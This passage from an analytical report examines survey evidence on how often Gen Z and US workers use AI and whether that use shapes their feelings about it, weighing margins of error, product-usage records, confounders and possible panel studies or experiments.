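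| US employees who use AI at work | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

These surveys are far more precise than the one on Gen Z. More than 23,000 employees answered in the third quarter of 2025 and again in February 2026. If weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the Gen Z survey, the margin of error would be slightly under 1 percentage point.

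The share of employees using AI at work a few times a week or more rose 9 points, from 19% to 28%, between the second quarter of 2025 and February 2026. The share of Gen Z using AI at least weekly rose 4 points from 47% over a slightly longer period. The 5-point difference barely exceeds its margin of error of about 4.5 points, so use probably grew faster among employees. Employees also had more room to grow because they started at a lower level.

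The share of employees using AI at work has grown more slowly recently. It rose by 5 points between the second and third quarters of 2025, but by only 1 point between the same quarters of 2026. Among employees who use AI at work, the share using it daily rose from 22% in the third quarter of 2025 to 30% a year later. The same could be happening among Gen Z, but the sample is too small to tell.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that one recent survey, by Hartley and colleagues, found a decrease in AI use at work, while Gallup and Bick's team both found continued increases.

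### Workers under 30

None of these trends is specific to young workers. Gallup's tracking page puts daily AI use at 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Young people are more likely than older ones to work in shops and restaurants, so the growth in AI use in office jobs may have reached fewer of them.

Workers under 30 appear to be about as likely as the average worker to use AI on the job. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 41% of employed adults under 30 used chatbots for work. At about the same time, 43% of all US workers used AI on the job, according to TechInformed. Age also seems to matter little among people who do similar work. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by Bick's team, says that age, education and sex explain little of why some workers use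 AI for more tasks than others. Experience matters more, since people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks.

If experience deepens use, a generation that started early should use AI more intensively each year, even if few new people start using it. That would contradict Gallup's description of use as "not deepening". But the people who use a tool longest are often those who found it most useful to begin with, so experience may partly reflect enthusiasm.

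An estimate of the share of work hours that people under 30 spend using AI would help to settle this, and the Real-Time Population Survey could probably supply one. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED Adds Data About the Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* announces 137 data series, some of them split by industry and occupation. An age split would need care because each quarterly survey includes about 3,500 workers, of whom perhaps 800 are under 30, and estimates for small groups are erratic. For production workers, such as machine operators, the share was 5.7%, 3.7% and 5.7% in three consecutive quarters. Combining a year of surveys would give a steadier figure.

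A measure based on work hours would still cover only part of Gen Z's AI use. It would leave out everyone under 18, all homework, and everything people do with AI in their own time.

### What product records add

AI companies can measure the amount of use directly, because their systems record each message and when the user sent it. In the example of the 50 young people, a company's records would show the rise from 50 questions to 300 without relying on anyone's memory. Records could also show whether young people's use drops when schools close for the summer, which Gallup can't measure because it ran both surveys in late winter. A large summer drop among teenagers and a smaller one among older users would be good evidence that schoolwork drives teenagers' use.

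Counting messages also avoids a weakness of counting time, which is that people could get more done with AI in fewer hours if it becomes faster. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI. But message counts don't measure how much work AI produces, because one request can produce a single sentence or a long piece of work.

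Product records are much less informative about who the users are. Bick and colleagues compared the work tasks people use AI for in their own survey with those in published analyses of chats from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The main reason seems to be that the companies' classifiers usually have the text of a chat but not the user's occupation, so a lawyer revising a contract can look much the same as a student revising an essay. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task.

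Users' ages are similarly hard to establish. A company that relies on the age users give will count a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 as an adult, and an analysis that excludes minors will miss those who give their real age. Siblings may share an account, and people who use a chatbot without logging in may not give an age. Each company also has records only of its own product's use. If a student switches from ChatGPT to Gemini, OpenAI's records show a lost user even though the student uses AI as much as before.

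Product records also leave out people who don't use the product, as Bick and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore can't calculate a figure like Gallup's 51% from these records without outside data on how many young people there are and how many have several accounts.

Young people's share of messages would be an especially poor test of a plateau. Suppose they send 40 of 100 messages one year and 60 of 200 the next. Their use has grown by half, but their share has fallen from 40% to 30%. This is realistic, since Pew found ChatGPT use growing much faster among people aged 30 to 49 than among younger adults. A better test would be messages per user among Americans born between 1997 and 2012, measured in the same weeks of 2025 and 2026.

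## Does use change feelings, or do feelings decide who uses AI?

In Gallup's 2026 survey, daily users were far more likely than non-users to be excited about AI (44% compared with 4%) and far less likely to be angry. Gallup calls frequency of use the strongest predictor of positive feelings, but this correlation doesn't show whether using AI causes those feelings.

The gap has at least four possible explanations. People may come to like AI as they use it. People who dislike AI may avoid it. Use and feelings may reinforce each other, so that someone who enjoys a chatbot uses it more and then likes it more. Or something else, such as a person's job prospects or field of study, may affect both use and feelings.

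A single survey can't separate these explanations, because all four predict happier users. They differ in what should happen over time and in an experiment:

| Explanation | If researchers follow the same people | If researchers pick people at random to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use improves feelings | People who start using AI more feel better about it later | They come to feel better than the others |
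| Dislike keeps people away | People who dislike AI at the start use it less later | Their feelings don't change |
| Each feeds the other | Both patterns appear, and users and non-users grow further apart | They feel better, then choose to use AI more |
| Something else drives both | A new job or course changes both use and feelings | Their feelings don't change |

More than one explanation can be true, and different ones may apply to different people.

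Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys are a weak test of whether users and non-users are growing apart. The gap in excitement between daily users and non-users shrank from about 52 percentage points to 40. But daily users were about six times as likely as non-users to be excited in 2025, and 11 times as likely in 2026. People also moved between the groups, so neither comparison shows how individuals' feelings changed.

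### Why non-users stay away

The most direct evidence that feelings affect use comes from asking non-users. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, gave 2,502 American adults who never use chatbots five possible reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
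| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Most non-users therefore seem to avoid AI by choice, and 40% said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months.

The reasons non-users gave are limited evidence of why they don't use AI. "Not interested" could mean that someone dislikes chatbots or has no need for one. The list also left out common worries among young people about jobs, cheating and harm to thinking. Some people may give a respectable reason for not using AI when they never really made a decision about it.

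Many people, for example, evidently use chatbots despite worrying about privacy. In the same Pew survey, 71% of all adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Non-users are 51% of adults, so even if all of them expected this, about 40% of chatbot users must have expected it too.

Only about one in eight of these non-users was under 30, because about a third of adults under 30 don't use chatbots, compared with about three-quarters of those aged 65 and over. Young non-users probably differ most from older ones in knowing how to use a chatbot. In the Lumina survey, only 14% of college students who avoid AI gave not knowing how to use it as a reason. Pew's sample included about 250 non-users under 30, enough to report their reasons separately with a margin of error of about ±7 points.

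### Did falling enthusiasm reduce use?

If feelings decide who uses AI, use should fall when feelings get worse. But between Gallup's two surveys, excitement fell by 14 points while the share of Gen Z using AI at least weekly rose by 4 points.

The size of the fall to expect can be estimated from the 2025 figures. About 62% of daily users and 45% of weekly users were excited that year. Together they made up about 24 of the 36 percentage points of Gen Z who were excited. So about 68% of excited people used AI at least weekly, compared with about 35% of everyone else. If excitement caused that whole 33-point difference, a 14-point fall in excitement would have reduced at least weekly use by:

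0.14 × 33 ≈ 4.6 points

Use would then have fallen from 47% to about 42%, but Gallup found 51%. Either excitement has a much smaller effect on use, or something else raised use by about 9 points in the same year. Schools gave students more access to AI, but that would have added only a point or two across the whole generation. Habit and obligation probably matter more. Someone who already uses ChatGPT for essays doesn't need to be excited about it to keep using it. And 52% of K-12 students told Gallup they would need to know how to use AI in college or other classes after high school.

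Differences between male and female students also suggest that doubts don't necessarily reduce use. The California School Boards Association's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that in the RAND survey of December 2025, 75% of female students and 59% of male students said AI harms critical thinking, yet the two groups were equally likely to use it. The doubts could still affect how often they use it. In Pew's survey of adults, Gottfried and colleagues found that nearly equal shares of men and women use chatbots, but 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily.

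Dislike probably explains more about who never starts using AI than about who stops. Nearly six in ten non-users in Gallup's survey were angry about AI, which is a plausible reason to refuse it. Users' feelings about AI worsened over the year, with no visible effect on overall use.

### Usefulness and harm

People may care more about whether AI helps them than whether it excites them. Belief that AI is useful also fell between Gallup's surveys, by 10 points for working faster, 7 for learning faster and 11 for coming up with new ideas.

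Product quality doesn't easily explain these declines, since AI models became more capable over the year. Users may have come to expect more, or noticed more errors. People who had come to dislike AI for other reasons may also have rated it lower on everything.

Heavier users are more likely to see benefits. Gallup's 2025 report leaves open whether they use AI more because they expect it to help, or see its benefits because they use it more. That year, 54% of daily users thought AI helped them come up with new ideas, 12 points above the Gen Z average. Their excitement was about 26 points above average, so they probably differ from other Gen Zers in more than how useful they find AI.

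The share expecting AI to harm careful thinking moved the other way, falling from 49% to 42%, although Gallup doesn't count this as a significant change. Gallup may have compared average answers on its five-point scale, from "help a lot" to "hurt a lot". The average could stay level if fewer people expected harm but more expected a lot of harm.

RAND found the opposite trend. The share of students who said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% over about ten months, according to MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps*. Education Week (2026) reports that the share rose from 55% to 65% among high school students, and that 70% of college students agreed in December.

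The two surveys may disagree because they asked different questions. Gallup asked about effects on respondents' own lives, while RAND asked about students' use of AI in general. A student could believe that AI is making classmates lazy without expecting it to damage their own thinking. Neither survey measured harm. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs the RAND panel, told Education Week that thinking AI harms your critical thinking "isn't proof" that it does, but added that a handful of studies show it working like a crutch.

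### Worry about work

The share of Gen Z workers who see more risk than benefit in workplace AI rose 11 points to 48%. That increase is probably outside the margin of error, which is about 7 points if roughly two-thirds of Gen Z adults have jobs. The share who told Gallup that the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 20% to 15%.

Other surveys found similar changes. Park reports that in June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. In a Gallup-Bentley University survey, 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The rise since 2025 was the largest of any age group.

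Gallup's Zach Hrynowski links Gen Z's growing anger to worse prospects for entry-level workers. He told Axios that someone in mid-career may be "playing around with AI" without feeling as threatened by it as Gen Z does. Pew's figures support only part of this. Young adults are no more likely than older adults to expect job losses, which 74% of people aged 30 to 49 and 72% of those aged 50 to 64 expect. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 37% of adults under 30 expect AI to affect them personally for the worse, compared with 30% of those aged 30 to 49. Young people may feel more at risk from the job losses that most adults expect.

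Job worries could explain why feelings got worse, but not necessarily why daily users feel better than non-users. To create that gap, those worries would have to make people both feel worse about AI and use it less. But a graduate who fears being replaced might practice with AI every day, hoping to stay employable. That would add unhappy people to the daily users and narrow the gap. Job prospects could create the gap only if the people who expect to gain from AI, such as business students, both like it more and use it more.

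### Could something else explain both?

Income is one plausible cause of both AI use and positive feelings about it. In Pew's February survey, 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. Upper-income adults were also twice as likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on them personally (34% compared with 17%). Richer people may have jobs that AI helps more and threatens less.

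But income can explain only a tiny part of the difference in feelings between users and non-users. Suppose users and non-users with similar incomes felt the same about AI. If about 30% of adults are in the lower income tier, 50% in the middle and 20% in the upper, Pew's figures imply that about 24% of users and 22% of non-users would expect a positive effect from AI. That gap is only 2 points, even though income is clearly linked to both use and feelings.

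This is because a shared cause works through two links, and its effect is the product of them. Suppose people with good job prospects were 30 points more likely to be excited about AI, and daily users were 30 points more likely than non-users to have good prospects. The resulting gap in excitement would be:

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9 points

Gallup found a gap of 40 points. Both differences would have to be about 63 points to explain all of it. No single background characteristic is likely to produce differences that large, although several together could explain a good part of the gap. A general liking for new technology might come close, but it is hard to separate from liking AI.

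Background matters for some groups. Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian adults use chatbots the most and are the only racial or ethnic group more likely to expect a positive personal effect than a negative one. These differences remained after Pew accounted for sex, age, income and education. A similar analysis of Gallup's data could compare daily users and non-users with the same job, field of study and parental use. If the gap in excitement stayed near 40 points, these shared causes of use and feelings would look much less important.

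### Does using AI improve feelings?

Users report benefits that could make them like AI more, but more of them report practical benefits than happiness or enjoyment. Among chatbot users of all ages in Pew's survey, 61% said chatbots help their productivity and 58% said chatbots help them stay informed. Just 16% said chatbots help their happiness, while 74% said they make no difference to it. Only 36% enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, and 25% enjoyed them not too much or not at all.

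Young users are less positive about creativity. Among adults under 30 who use chatbots, about 38% say chatbots help their creativity and 30% say chatbots hurt it.

These answers come from people who kept using chatbots, which can make the effect of use look better than it is. Suppose 100 people with no strong views try a chatbot. Half like it and continue, while the other half dislike it and stop. A survey would find happy users and unhappy non-users, even though trying the chatbot had improved as many opinions as it had worsened. Gallup's non-users include people who have stopped, so some of the gap between users' and non-users' feelings could come from people quitting because they disliked AI.

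If use generally improved feelings, concern might be expected to fall in groups that took up AI. Pew's surveys cover both over about three years. The figures for ChatGPT come from Park and McClain, and those for concern from Park:

| Age | Change in ChatGPT use, 2023 to 2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +28 points | +13 points |
| 30–49 | +34 points | +3 points |
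| 50–64 | +24 points | −12 points |
| 65 and over | +15 points | −2 points |

People aged 50 to 64 became less concerned as their use grew, which fits the expectation. Adults under 30 became more concerned even though their use also grew, but their concern might have risen even more without that growth.

RAND's figures show why trends of this kind are a poor test. In December 2025, 60% of students who used AI said it harms critical thinking, compared with 78% of those who didn't, according to CSBA. If using AI caused this whole 18-point difference, the 14-point rise from May to December in the share of students using AI for homework would have reduced concern by only about 2.5 points (0.14 × 18). Concern instead rose by 13 points, so a much larger change from other causes would have hidden any reassuring effect of use.

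### Following people and running experiments

A better test would be a panel study, in which researchers interview the same people at least twice. They could check whether people who used AI more after the first interview came to like it more than others who had felt the same about it at the start. They could also compare people who started out using it equally, to see whether those who liked it less later cut back. Gallup, Pew and RAND publish figures for groups of young people, not for individuals.

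Standing survey panels make such a study fairly practical because researchers can survey the same members again. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on questions about AI use from April, August and November 2025, and questions about AI's possible effects on society from August and November. If enough people answered in both August and November, NORC could link each person's answers across the two months.

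Few people change their habits quickly, so a panel study may include few new users. If one in 20 members of Gen Z started using AI at least weekly in a given year, a panel the size of Gallup's 2026 sample would contain about 80 of them. The margin of error for measures of their feelings would be at least ±11 points. A panel study also can't fully rule out shared causes. For example, starting an office job may lead someone both to begin using AI and to become more hopeful about it.

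An experiment avoids that problem because chance decides who uses AI. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a group to use a chatbot every day for several months, then compare how the two halves feel. If daily use raised the share who feel excited from 22% to 42%, a study with about 80 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

People don't always do as they are asked, and many in the other half would use AI anyway. A more realistic experiment would offer free access and training to a random half. If the offer raised the share using AI daily by 20 percentage points, the share who felt excited would differ between the halves by only 4 points (0.20 × 20), even if daily use made people 20 points more likely to be excited. Detecting that difference would take about 1,800 people in each half, more in total than took part in either of Gallup's Gen Z surveys.

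A useful study of people under 30 would need to measure anger and worry about work as well as trust. It should also run long enough for the novelty of AI to wear off, and include people who currently refuse to use it. They are the hardest group to recruit, but also the most important, because Gallup's advice is partly about winning them over.

Gallup's international study found a link between frequent AI use, greater trust and lower worry, but Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, said "we do not know which direction that relationship runs" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

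### Why groups can differ from individuals

Within Gen Z, people who use AI more feel better about it. But across age groups, adults under 30 are both the most likely to use chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of them expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of adults 65 and over.

Both patterns can be true at once. The next table uses Pew's real totals, but the split between users and non-users is invented. It assumes that users in both age groups are 18 points less pessimistic than non-users, the same gap as in RAND's question about critical thinking.

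| Age | Share who use chatbots | Pessimistic users (invented) | Pessimistic non-users (invented) | Pessimistic overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 42% | 60% | 48% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 21% | 39% | 35% |

In each age group, users are less pessimistic than non-users. Young people use AI more than older people but are still more pessimistic overall, because being young is linked to pessimism for other reasons, such as having a whole career ahead. Their greater use offsets only part of that difference. Concluding from the group totals that chatbots make people pessimistic would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds for the individuals in them.

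Some of the age gap in pessimism arises because older people were more often unsure. Among people aged 65 and over, 21% were unsure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those under 30. Excluding unsure respondents narrows the gap from 13 points to about 8.

The reversal is also recent. In 2023, 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of those aged 50 to 64. Young people used AI more and worried less, the same pattern seen among individuals. By June 2026, the share had risen to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Young people still used AI more, which suggests that something other than the amount of use changed their views.

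The pattern across countries is similar but less regular. Gallup's international study with Microsoft surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026. In 34 of them, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries, with the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all near the top. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful. Even among daily users in the United States, 68% said they were worried, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets*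 (2026), an article on a French technology site.

Gault reports that positive feelings generally rose with adoption across the 37 countries, though the United States was an exception, so it would be wrong to conclude that use makes countries worried. Begeek reports that China and wealthy Singapore are far more optimistic. Culture, news coverage and trust in institutions could matter more than use. Diego-Rosell suggested that the stress people already live with may affect how they see AI.

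People can be worried and positive about AI at once, which explains some of the apparent paradox. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both, so a country can rank high on each.

Pew Research Center's earlier survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, found a similar pattern among individuals. People who used the internet less often were more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Yet internet use is very common in the United States, and about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the countries.

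### Would structured use build confidence?

Gallup advises employers and educators to offer "structured, purposeful AI engagement", which it says should build competence and confidence. This would work best if using AI improves how people feel about it, but would do little if daily users feel better mainly because people who dislike AI avoid it.

The past year was a rough test of part of the idea, because more schools introduced rules and gave students access to AI. The share of K-12 students who expected to know how to use AI in daily life after high school rose from 44% to 56%, well beyond the margin of error. But excitement across Gen Z fell by 14 points. If it had stayed level among students, who are about a third of the generation, it would have had to fall by about 21 points among adults. Students very likely became less excited too, even as they became more confident in their skills.

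Access and rules aren't the same as good teaching, so this doesn't show that structured lessons would fail. In 2025, Gallup found that 57% of students whose schools had clear rules expected to have the skills they needed. Students at schools that banned AI were less confident than those at schools without a clear policy. Lessons may well build competence, but students who are confident using AI may still doubt that it's good for them.

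Training also doesn't address many of the reasons people give for disliking or avoiding AI. Fewer than a third of non-users of all ages told Pew that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason they didn't use them. Learning to write better prompts won't create more entry-level jobs, and students who learn how much AI can do might worry more about finding one.

The case for structure is stronger when the worry is about AI's effect on thinking. Schwartz argues that schools should be explicit about when and how students can use AI, so that it deepens their thinking instead of eroding it. If lessons made students attempt a problem before asking a chatbot, they might worry less because the risk would be lower. Schools could check this by introducing such lessons in randomly chosen classes and testing how well all students work without AI. They should measure enthusiasm separately, because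 a good course might teach students to use AI well while giving them sound reasons to distrust some of its answers.
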